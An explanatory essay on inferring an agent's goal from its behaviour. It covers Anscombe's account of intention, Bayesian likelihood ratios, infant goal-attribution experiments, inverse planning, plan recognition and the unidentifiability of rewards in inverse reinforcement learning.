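# Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour when the same act could serve several goals

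## One act, several possible goals

Inferring an agent's goal means working out from its behaviour what outcome it is trying to bring about. People do this all day without much thought, as when a driver slows down after seeing a pedestrian at the kerb glance over her shoulder. Juries do it when they decide whether a killing was murder. Psychologists do it with infants, biologists with animals, and engineers with computer programs that choose their own steps. In every case, the same behaviour can serve different goals, so an observer may see everything an agent did and still not know which goal it was pursuing.

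A standard example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in a passage reprinted on the University of Notre Dame's teaching page *Anscombe's Intention*. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody can notice until it is too late for a cure. The house is home to a group of party chiefs and their families. The chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner expects some good men to come to power once the people in the house are dead, and he has told the pumper all of this.

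Anscombe asks what a man is doing as he moves his arm up and down to work a pump, and many answers are true. He is contracting certain muscles and generating certain substances in his nerve fibres. He is casting a shadow on a rockery that looks, from one spot, like a face. He is also making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm, filling the cistern, poisoning the household and perhaps saving a great many lives.

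The man could make the same arm movements while knowing and wanting different things. He may not know about the poison and be working for his wages. He may know about it and not care. He may want the chiefs dead for the sake of the government that will follow, or because they killed his brother. A film of him pumping would look the same in all four cases.

### Goals, means and side effects

For the man who wants a better government, that government is the *goal*, the outcome he acts for. The deaths, and the pumping that leads to them, are his *means*, the things he does or brings about to reach the goal. The clicking and the shadow are *side effects*, results that are neither his goal nor a means to it. *Foresight* does not turn a side effect into a goal or a means. The clicking is still a side effect if he has used the pump every day for a year and fully expects it.

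*Intention* covers both his goal and the means he has adopted, so he intends the deaths even if he would gladly have had the new government without them. The deaths are also a goal of sorts in relation to the pumping, since he pumps to cause them. This is why "what is he after?" often has more than one correct answer.

A *motive* need not specify an outcome. Anscombe treats motive as a broader notion than intention. Some motives, like revenge, refer to something in the past, and others, like friendship, put the act in a certain light. The avenger and the reformer at the pump have different motives, but both intend to kill the chiefs.

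Philosophers disagree about the man who knows the water is poisoned and doesn't care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009), a man who keeps pumping for pay after he learns this poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. For Anscombe, the answer "I was only doing my job" does not mark an act as intentional, though she then asks whether a man can settle his intentions just by saying what they are. Much of this dispute is about the word "intentionally". The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, distinguishes *intended* action, where the agent acts in order to bring a result about, from *intentional* action, which he regards as an extension of that idea. The indifferent worker may well poison people intentionally in the extended sense, and he may deserve the blame for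 it, but poisoning them is not his goal. He foresees it as a side effect, just as one of the two bombers in a well-known example of Michael Bratman's foresees civilian deaths.

### Intentional under one description

Anscombe thinks the pumper performs one act with several true descriptions, and that the act is intentional under some of them and not under others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally strikes a man and unintentionally strikes his father.

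Whether someone does something intentionally depends on how he conceives of what he is doing. Ordinarily, a true sentence stays true when we replace one phrase with another for the same thing. If I touched the plank, and the plank is Smith's, then I touched Smith's plank. This substitution can fail in sentences about what someone does intentionally. A man who doesn't know that a plank is Smith's may intentionally saw the plank without intentionally sawing Smith's plank, even though the two are the same act.

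Anscombe tests whether an act is intentional under a given description by asking the agent "Why are you doing that?", in the sense that calls for a reason. The answer "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects the question. Anscombe notes that the agent may be lying, but if he is sincere, the act was not intentional under that description. "For no particular reason" does not reject the question, because an idle act can still be intentional. Substantive answers tend to form a chain. A man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people in the house. Each answer gives the intention with which he does what the previous answer described. Making the pump click is not part of this chain. If he is also beating out a tune for a friend, the clicking belongs to a second chain that starts from the same arm movement.

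An observer can check most of the descriptions by ordinary inspection, such as testing the water or listening to the pump. But he can't determine this way which descriptions belong to the chain or where the chain stops.

### The odds on each goal

Probability theory gives a compact way to say how far behaviour can help. Call two candidate goals G₁ and G₂, and the observed behaviour B. Bayes's rule, in its odds form, is

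P(G₁ | B) / P(G₂ | B) = [P(G₁) / P(G₂)] × [P(B | G₁) / P(B | G₂)]

The left side is the *posterior odds*, how much more probable the first goal is than the second once the observer has seen B. The first bracket is the *prior odds*, the same comparison before the observer saw B. The second bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of B if the agent has the first goal divided by its probability if the agent has the second.

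Suppose the observer starts out thinking that a man at this pump is 99 times as likely to be an ignorant wage-earner as a poisoner, so the prior odds on poisoning are 1 to 99. Both would be nearly certain to pump steadily, and equally so, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 and leaves the posterior odds at 1 to 99. Another hour of steady pumping would not change them either, so watching the man pump steadily gives the observer no evidence about his goal.

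It matters that the ratio is exactly 1, because a thousand independent observations with a ratio of 1.01 each would multiply the odds by about 21,000. Pump strokes are far from independent, though. Once the man has found his rhythm, each stroke follows predictably from the last, whichever goal he has.

Suppose somebody offers him a glass of water from the house tap, and he refuses it. Say the probability of refusal is 0.9 if he is a poisoner and 0.05 if he is a worker who doesn't know about the poison, since such a worker may not be thirsty. The likelihood ratio is 18, which raises the odds that he is a poisoner from 1:99 to 2:11. But a worker who knows about the poison and only wants his pay would also refuse with probability 0.9, so the likelihood ratio between him and the poisoner is 1. The refusal is evidence that the man knows about the poison, but it doesn't help the observer tell whether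 a man who knows also wants the deaths. A goal makes behaviour likely or unlikely only in combination with beliefs about the situation, so the observer is really comparing pairs of a goal and a set of beliefs, and there are many more of those than there are goals.

Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when two explanations fit the evidence equally well. Resolving it requires finding behaviour that is more probable under one explanation than under the other.

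### What the observer is looking for

So far "the man's goal" has stood for something definite that the evidence might reveal. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing it is.

On the most widely held account, a goal is a mental state that causes the act. Donald Davidson, who gave this account its modern form in 1963, thought that a desire and a belief explain an act only if they also cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry illustrates his argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut, and he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus has some. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. He had both desires, and the walk to the shop would have been the same for either. Davidson's answer is that the desire for a haircut caused the trip and the desire for soda did not. This is a good reason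 to believe that, when an act could serve several of an agent's desires, there is a further fact about which one caused it.

Bratman also explained action by a mental state, but he took that state to be intention rather than desire. A person who wants clean teeth will stay at home until she *intends* to see the dentist. Once people form an intention, they have settled what to do and plan other steps around it, so someone who has decided on a holiday in Daytona Beach goes on to book a hotel there. These steps help an observer infer the goal, because someone with only an idle wish wouldn't take them.

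Davidson saw that a desire and a belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens, but he does not let go intentionally. Many defenders of the causal account now require the mental state to keep guiding the movement as conditions change. Others drop causes and appeal to what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. On this view, health was her reason if she would still have eaten it had it been bland, but not had it been unhealthy. The two accounts differ greatly in their metaphysics, but their practical implications for an observer are much the same.

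Anscombe held that an intention is the order of means and ends in what the agent does, which his answers to "Why?" would bring out. She denied that calling an act intentional mentions any extra feature that accompanies it. Her best reason is that such a feature would let an agent choose what he intends by what he tells himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* entry describes her contempt for the idea that a bomber can make the deaths of innocent people "accidental" by directing his intention elsewhere, as if intending were a remark one makes to oneself. Someone who pumps in order to kill still intends to kill, even if he mutters that he is only exercising his arm. On her account, the agent knows what he is doing without observing himself, but he can't change the order of means and ends by thinking something else.

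Daniel Dennett offered a third answer, which he called the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On Dennett's view, if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, then it has those beliefs and wants, and there is no further test to pass. The advantage of the strategy is that one explanation can cover many different movements. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body but would still miss that countless different finger movements would all have placed the same order for shares. At the pump, if the handle snaps and the man fetches a bucket, we need a new muscle-by-muscle account, but "he wants that cistern full" still explains what he does. The strategy also works on a crow or a chess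 program, which can't answer "Why?".

The three views differ in the extreme case where two goals both fit everything an agent would ever do or say, in any circumstances. Davidson could hold that one of them is still the real goal, because one desire caused the acts. Dennett accepted that there may be no deeper fact to settle such a tie. On Anscombe's view, it is hard to see what the tie would consist in if the agent could tell us which order his acts have. Observers are hardly ever in that position, because they have only a small sample of what an agent would do, and all three views give them reason to want a larger one.

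### Duff's objection to hidden states

Duff thinks that the idea of inferring an intention from behaviour can rest on a mistake. He objects to a common claim among judges and legal writers that nobody can look into a defendant's mind, so a jury must infer the hidden mental state from what it can observe. Duff argues that, taken strictly, this claim implies that we observe only a body making "colourless movements", a phrase he takes from the behaviourist Clark Hull, and not an action.

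Duff has three objections. First, an inference from the seen to the unseen normally relies on cases where people have observed both together, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. But each of us has observed only one mind alongside its behaviour, our own, and one case is a poor basis for conclusions about everyone else. Second, we readily infer that Ian intends to go to London when he buys a rail ticket there, but we could infer nothing from a bare description of how his limbs moved at the counter. Third, if intentions were quite distinct from behaviour, it should be conceivable that no one ever does what they intend. Duff holds that it isn't, because a state with no tendency to lead to the act would not count as an intention.

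He proposes instead that we see actions directly. For example, a witness in a pub who sees Ian punch Pat sees an assault and the intention in it, without inferring either from the movement of Ian's fist.

A defender of inference has decent replies to Duff, who says himself that he has only sketched objections to dualism, not refuted it. Duff supplies one of these replies. Someone with experience sees at a glance that a mark on the skin is a burn, but calling it a burn implies that heat caused it, so the description contains an inference he no longer notices making. Duff answers that we should then be able to describe the bare movements we started from, and we can't. But people are bad at listing the cues they rely on in many tasks they do well, so this failure doesn't show that there were no cues.

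The argument from conceivability resembles one that Davidson had already answered when other philosophers made it. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things. Duff's version is somewhat stronger because it concerns what intentions generally do rather than how we describe a single one, but the same reply seems to cover it. Nothing would count as a poison if it never harmed anyone, yet a doctor can infer poison in the cistern from the illness in the house. The philosopher Jeff Speaks (2004) makes a point against Anscombe in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* that also helps with the worry about relying on one's own case. Physicists learn about electrons from the blips they cause on a measuring device, and it doesn't follow that electrons depend on blips. The inference is justified because it predicts further blips, even if nobody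 has ever seen an electron beside its blip.

The most useful reply to Duff accepts much of what he says. He allows that we can often doubt why someone did what we saw her do. If Jane is walking towards a fight, for example, she may mean to stop it or to join in. He agrees that in such cases we may have to infer, and that we infer from actions to the wider pattern they belong to, which includes their context, what the agent would count as success, and what she would do if things were different. Bayes's rule does not require B to be a bare bodily movement. B can be "he is pumping water into the cistern", which already describes an action, and evidence can still bear on whether he does it for wages or to bring about the deaths.

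Duff's objection does require the observer to word B carefully. "He is pumping water" fits every candidate goal. If the observer instead records "he is murdering the household" as what he saw, he has put the conclusion into the evidence, and no likelihood ratio can correct for that. Neutral wording is easy to find for a neighbour at a pump. It is harder to find for an animal or a machine whose repertoire we don't share, because the everyday names for its actions may already imply a goal it doesn't have.

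## Efficient action as a sign of the goal

An observer who has described an act in neutral words still has to judge how probable it would be under each candidate goal. One way is to assume that agents don't waste effort. If a woman follows a curved path around a pond to a bench, the water explains the curve, and the bench is a good guess at her goal. If she follows the same curve across an open lawn, the bench is a worse guess, because she could have walked straight to it.

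The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely call this the *principle of rational action*. They write in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) that an outcome explains an action if and only if the observer sees the action as the most justifiable way to reach that outcome in the physical situation. The idea is close to Dennett's intentional stance but requires less of the observer. To explain that a chicken crossed the road to get to the other side, she needs to know about the road, the crossing and the other side, but she doesn't need to credit the chicken with a wish or a belief. The principle links an action, the obstacles around it and a goal, so someone who knows two of these can often work out the third.

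### What infants expect of an agent

Some of the best evidence that people reason this way comes from infants. Because infants can't yet say what they think, experimenters measure where they look. They show an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, which they call *habituation*, then show two variations and time how long the infant looks at each. *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* describes the usual interpretation, which is that the infant has formed an expectation and looks longer at the event that violates it. Strictly, a difference in looking time shows only that the infant told the two events apart, so this interpretation depends heavily on which events the experimenter chose.

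In Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments, infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys. During habituation, the hand always went to the same toy in the same place, so the infants could take either the toy or the place as its goal. Woodward then swapped the toys. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the other toy than when it went to the new place for the original toy. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the pattern. When an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead, nine-month-olds did not show the pattern.

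This suggests that infants connect a grasping hand with the toy more than with the place. But Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that they may only be distinguishing one outcome from another. The result doesn't show that they see the hand as reaching *in order to* get the toy. To test that, an experimenter has to keep the outcome the same and vary whether the action is needed to achieve it.

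In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle and came to rest against a large circle. Then they removed the rectangle. In one test event the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was familiar and the straight path was new. A later study found the same in nine-month-olds.

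The experimenters used a control group to test whether infants simply find jumps more interesting than straight lines. These infants saw the same jump during habituation, but with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. They then saw the same test events as in the main experiment and did not look longer at the jump, so the main result depended on whether the jump had served a purpose when infants first saw it.

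Infants apply the same standard to human hands. Csibra describes a study by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville in which 12-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. After the experimenters swapped the toys, the infants looked longer if the hand touched the same box as before, which no longer held that toy. When the toys had stood in front of the boxes, so that opening a box did not help in getting a toy, the infants did not come to expect the hand to follow the toy to the other box.

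Csibra and his colleagues also tested whether infants can infer a goal that they never see an agent reach. In their animation, a large ball followed a small one. The small ball slipped through a gap that was too narrow for the large ball, which went around the barriers and followed it off the screen. Twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour after the experimenters had widened the gap. Other infants of the same age saw the small ball come to a halt, and looked longer if the large ball went past it than if it stopped beside it. Both results make sense if the infants had worked out that the large ball was trying to catch the small one. (By 18 months, infants can also infer a goal from an attempt that fails.)

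Wagner's *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* describes a finding by Csibra's group that infants also infer unseen obstacles. When they see an object make an apparently pointless jump as it passes behind a screen, they conclude that the screen hides a barrier. So an inefficient action may be a sign that something is in the way, and doesn't always count against a goal.

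### The lamp and the blanket

In 2002, Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király published an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. In one condition she was using both hands to hold a blanket closed around herself, and in the other her hands were free. When the infants then had the lamp to themselves, most copied the head touch if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if her hands had been busy.

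The paper explained this by efficiency. When a woman's hands are busy, using her forehead is a sensible way to light a lamp, and an infant with free hands has no reason to copy her. If she uses her forehead when her hands are free, she must have some reason for preferring it, so the infant tries it too. On this account, called *rational imitation*, 14-month-olds treat the inefficiency as a sign that the head touch mattered to her.

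*Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) replicated the basic result. Ten of 14 infants (71%) copied the head touch when the woman's hands had been free, compared with 4 of 14 (29%) when her hands had been busy. All the infants also touched the lamp with their hands.

But Beisert and colleagues suspected that the odd sight of a woman suddenly wrapping herself in a blanket had distracted the infants from what she did with her head. To test this, they had her wrap herself up at the start of a five-minute warm-up with another group of infants, so that they could get used to it. Her hands were just as busy when she lit the lamp, yet 11 of 15 infants (73%) copied the head touch. Rational imitation predicts that few would, since these infants had more time to notice that she couldn't use her hands.

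They also tried to distract infants while the woman's hands were free, by putting two red smiley faces on the table. The share who copied her fell to 8 of 15 (53%), but this did not differ significantly from either original condition. The evidence for distraction therefore comes mostly from the warm-up group, and the warm-up may have done more than make the blanket familiar. The woman spent part of it kicking a ball to the infant, which could have made it seem that doing things without hands was part of the game.

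Markus Paulus and colleagues had proposed a different explanation the year before, which they called *motor resonance*. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they bend down to touch a lamp with their heads. The woman in the original study had her hands on the table only when they were free, so her posture matched a movement the infants could make only in that condition. In Paulus and colleagues' own experiments, infants seldom copied a woman who held her hands in the air, but often copied one who had a ball in each hand. The result with the balls is hard to reconcile with rational imitation, because the woman's hands were busy. But motor resonance doesn't easily explain the result from Beisert's warm-up group, since the wrapped-up woman's posture didn't match the infants' either. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant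 imitation*, also argued that other explanations fit the results that Paulus and colleagues reported.

A later study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, did not find the original difference. Ten of 20 infants copied the head touch within 20 seconds when a blanket had covered the experimenter's hands, and 4 of 10 did when her hands had been visible. No infants in a baseline group used their heads, so those who copied the action had learned it from watching. With only ten infants in one condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the small difference it did find was in the opposite direction from the original.

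The lamp experiment is therefore weak evidence that infants judge efficiency. The looking-time studies are stronger evidence, because the jump over the rectangle and the jump beside it were the same movement, and neither a blanket nor a matching posture can explain the difference. Infants also do not seem to need experience of an action to interpret it. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that infants who could not yet reach for objects could infer the goals of other people's reaches.

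### Inverse planning

So far, an action has been either efficient or not, but an observer needs numbers to calculate a likelihood ratio. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) supplied them in *Action understanding as inverse planning* by starting from the agent's problem. A planner uses a goal and a map to work out what to do, while *inverse planning* starts with what an agent did and infers the goal that would make it a sensible plan.

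The first step is to work out what each available action would cost the agent under a given goal. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a step up, down, left or right costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2 and standing still costs 1, until the agent arrives. Let C(a, G) be the expected total cost of reaching goal G if the agent begins with action a. The second step turns these costs into probabilities:

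P(a | G) = exp(−β × C(a, G)) / Σ exp(−β × C(a′, G))

The sum runs over every action a′ that the agent could take at that point, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Cheaper actions are more probable, and the number β sets how much more. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the cheapest action. For a whole path, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the steps. The last step is Bayes's rule:

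P(G | actions) ∝ P(actions | G) × P(G)

Suppose an agent comes to a junction. Goal A is five steps away to the left. Turning right first would add a step out and a step back, so reaching A would take seven steps. Goal B is behind a wall, six steps away whether the agent turns left or right. The observer thinks A and B are equally likely and sets β to 1.

The agent turns left. If it is heading for A, a left turn has probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷), or about 0.88. If it is heading for B, both options are equally efficient, so the probability is 0.50. The likelihood ratio is about 1.76, and the probability that the goal is A rises from 0.50 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or about 0.64.

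The probability of A depends on how much shorter the left route is than the right, which is two steps for an agent heading for A and none for one heading for B. It doesn't depend on the left route being five steps to A and six to B. If B were a hundred steps further away by both routes, the probability of A would still be 0.64. The probability also depends on β. At β = 0.1, the left turn raises the probability of A only to about 0.52, since such an erratic agent might easily have turned left by accident. Even if the agent were perfectly efficient, this one turn could not raise the probability above two-thirds, because half of the agents heading for B would also turn left.

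Now suppose the left turn leads into a corridor that the agent must go down to reach either goal. Each step forward is equally probable under A and B, so the probability of A stays at 0.64 throughout the corridor, just as steady pumping did not change the odds of poisoning.

### How well it matches people's judgements

Baker and colleagues compared this model with the judgements of 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool. They told the volunteers that scientists had filmed intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. In each of 99 animations, an alien appeared as a dot on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

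In some of them, a wall stood between the alien and the goals, with a gap that gave a shorter route to B. If the alien went around the wall instead, the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest moves suited both goals equally well. When the wall had no gap, they rated A and B about equally after the same detour. They were taking into account that an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

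Real agents don't always head straight for one place. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman walking down the street who stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be heading to her next errand. They built a version of the model for each possibility. They also tested a simple rule in which the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards. In a further experiment, 16 volunteers watched a whole path and judged the alien's goal at an earlier point. In another, 23 volunteers saw an alien make up to four journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the average correlation of each version with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

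| Version | Goal partway through | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Errand on the way to a final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best figure in each column is very high, but the 0.97 in the first column is only slightly above the 0.96 for a rule that uses only the last move. In most of these mazes, all the versions give similar answers. The evidence for inverse planning comes from the animations where they differ, such as those with a gap in the wall. In those animations, people used the whole path.

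No single version did best throughout. An observer has to decide in advance what kinds of goal to consider, because a long enough list of errands will fit any path exactly. Baker and colleagues deal with this by giving a goal with an errand a lower prior probability than a simple one, so inferring an errand takes stronger evidence than a small deviation on the way home. If a man passes through the same street corner on his way home from work, from the doctor and from a meeting across town, he probably has business there. The volunteers likewise inferred an errand more readily when the detour was longer and when the alien repeated it from different starting places.

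These correlations measure agreement between the model and people, and both could be wrong about an agent. The aliens' only goals were the ones the experimenters drew paths for. The volunteers also knew from the start that they were watching intelligent agents, and in the two experiments on inferring goals they could see the candidates on the screen. An observer of a real agent may have neither advantage. The model also needs a penalty for every action, and in the mazes that penalty was distance, but someone out for a stroll may prefer a longer route. Proofs also show that many goals can remain possible even when an agent's choices are completely known.

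### Comparing the cheapest plans

Inverse planning in this form requires the cost of every action in every situation under every goal, and it requires the observer to have seen every step. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to manage with less. For each candidate goal, they ask an ordinary planning program for two plans. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the order they occurred, possibly with other actions in between. The other is the cheapest plan that does not. If O stands for the observations, the cost difference is

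Δ(G) = cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)

and the probability of the observations under the goal is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ(G)))

At the junction, the cheapest plan for A that includes the left turn costs 5 and the cheapest without it costs 7, so Δ is −2 and the probability of the turn is 0.88. For B, Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.50. These probabilities are the same as before, so the probability of A is again 0.64. In the corridor, every plan for either goal includes the observed steps, so their probability is 1 under both goals and they don't help distinguish A from B.

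The method is useful because it makes a comparison with a plan that lacks the observations. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner had checked only whether the observed actions belonged to some optimal plan for a goal. After the left turn, that test would keep both A and B and could not rank them. It also makes no allowance for an agent's mistakes. In one of their examples, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. Its path is not the shortest to any of them, so the 2009 test rules out all six, including the right one.

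The observer can still rank the six goals by cost difference. After six steps, the lowest-cost path to goal A that follows the observed steps has a cost of about 11.2, compared with 8.1 for the best path that doesn't, a difference of about 3.2. For goal C the difference is only 0.8. With β at 1, the observed steps are about seven and a half times as probable under C as under A. The agent is actually heading for E, which is clearly the most probable goal after eleven steps.

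Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems in which a program had followed a plan for a hidden goal. In one, the program stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and in another it played a hacker attacking a set of servers. With a planner that always finds the most efficient plan, the hidden goal was among the most likely every time when the method saw half of the actions, and in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of problem, when it saw a tenth. Ties were common with so few actions. On the blocks problem, six words on average were equally likely after a tenth of the actions, and about two after half of them.

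Unlike the maze experiments, these tests had a right answer. But the hidden plans came from agents that suited the method. In four of the six sets, they were the most efficient plans available, and in all six, the agent and the observer both knew the starting situation and every action had a predictable effect. The method can also distort the probabilities, because it compares only the most efficient plan that matches the observations with the most efficient plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans of each kind there are. If an agent has four equally efficient ways to reach a goal and only one matches the observations, the method gives the observations a 50% probability under that goal, when 25% would be more reasonable.

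### When efficiency misleads

At the junction, an observer can go wrong if the agent does not choose its route for efficiency. Suppose the agent turns left out of habit, as a commuter might after years of walking that way. It would turn left whichever goal it had, so the true likelihood ratio is 1. An observer who assumes the agent is comparing routes will still raise the probability of A to 0.64.

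Rituals and dances cause a different problem. A priest who walks three times around an altar before lighting a candle takes an inefficient route to the candle because the walking is part of what he means to do. An observer can allow for this by adding "to perform exactly these movements" to the candidate goals. But any behaviour is a perfectly efficient way of performing itself, so a goal of this kind would fit any behaviour. It therefore needs a low prior probability, and good evidence for it would be that the priest does the same thing when nothing obliges him to.

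An agent's false beliefs can mislead an observer because the agent plans according to what it believes. If it wrongly believes that the left-hand passage is blocked, it will turn right even when it is heading for A. An observer who knows that the passage is open will then give A a probability of only 0.19. Csibra and Gergely recognised that the simple principle of rational action fails for actions based on false beliefs and for pretend play, because neither is justifiable in the actual situation. They suggest that this is why children go on to attribute beliefs and desires. The action makes sense once the child judges it against the world as the agent imagines it. Baker and colleagues excluded such cases from their mazes by assuming that the agent could see everything.

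An agent may also choose its route with the observer in mind. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call a plan *legible* if it best distinguishes the agent's goal from the other candidates to an observer. A robot working in a team with people might use such plans to show them early what it is about to do. At the junction, both routes to B take six steps, but turning right raises the observer's probability for B to 0.81, so an agent heading for B can be legible without taking a longer route.

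The same agent can hide its goal in just as few steps by turning left, which makes A look more likely. An agent heading for A must turn right to hide its goal, which wastes two steps. An observer who suspects concealment should therefore be most careful where several routes are about equally good.

The likelihoods change if the observer suspects deception. Suppose the observer is sure that an agent heading for B would always turn left to hide its goal. A left turn then has probability 1 under B and 0.88 under A, so the probability of A falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47. But an agent heading for B that expects this reasoning can turn right, and the observer, certain that no agent heading for B would do that, will conclude that the agent is heading for A.

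## What choices alone cannot settle

More footage would often have helped the volunteers who watched Baker's aliens. But even if an observer knew what an agent would do in every situation it could face, she could not work out its goal from its choices alone. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this, and their proofs also show which further assumptions or observations she would need.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

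Most of the proofs come from machine learning. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or action a number, and a *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state. A reward function can represent the goal of reaching a kitchen by giving a high number to arriving there and zero to everything else. It can also represent several goals and the trade-offs between them.

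*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding a reward function that a given policy maximises. It resembles inverse planning, but without a short list of candidate goals. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

One member of that set is a reward of zero everywhere. Under this reward every action is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of experiments can rule it out, because an agent with nothing to gain may happen to act exactly as an agent with a real goal would.

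An observer can dismiss the zero reward if she assumes that an indifferent agent picks at random. A hundred identical choices between two options would then have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Other rewards are harder to dismiss because they predict the agent's behaviour just as precisely as the true one.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a dog is in a garden. It can stay there or go to the porch, and from the porch it can go back to the garden or into the kitchen, where its journey ends. The reward function R gives the dog 10 for entering the kitchen and 0 for any other move. The dog discounts future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step.

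To build a different reward function, give each state a number Φ, called its *potential*, and set

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Let Φ be 20 for the porch and 0 for the garden and the kitchen. The rewards are then:

| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Garden to garden | 0 | 0 |
| Garden to porch | 0 | 18 |
| Porch to garden | 0 | −20 |
| Porch to kitchen | 10 | −10 |

The best policy under R′ is the same as before, although someone who saw only R′ would think that the dog loves the porch and dislikes the kitchen. From the porch, the dog gets −10 for going into the kitchen. If it goes back to the garden instead, it gets −20, and the best it can then do is return to the porch and enter the kitchen, for a total of −11.9. So the dog still does better by going straight into the kitchen.

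This works because the dog loses each state's potential when it leaves, having gained the same amount when it arrived. Over a whole journey, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting point, so every route from the same place gains or loses the same amount overall. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that such *potential-based shaping* never changes which policies are best, whatever the potentials.

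Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits a given policy in a given environment. They assumed a slightly erratic agent that usually takes the better action, as Baker's model does. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, the reward functions that fit are

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(next state)]

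Here λ measures how erratic the agent is, E is the average over possible next states, and v represents how much the agent values being in a state, including everything that may follow. v can be any function of the state because the policy doesn't fully determine the reward function. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1), since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined.

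If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This agent never looks ahead and likes each action for its own sake. The goal "to perform exactly these movements", which would explain any ritual, is therefore always among the solutions. Researchers often select one reward function from the set by adding a rule, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls a normalisation. The rule makes calculation easier, but it is a convention and gives no evidence that the agent has that reward.

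### When the differences matter

Often it makes no difference which of these reward functions is right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question the observer cares about. For example, the observer can use any of them to find a good policy in the environment where the agent was observed.

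*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes two applications that illustrate the difference. Google researchers inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Since the recommendations were for the same kind of trip, the reward function didn't have to be the drivers' real one. Economists in Denmark had a harder task because they inferred what car buyers wanted from purchases made under very high taxes on new cars, then predicted what people would buy if the taxes were much lower. Two reward functions that fit the old purchases equally well could give different predictions.

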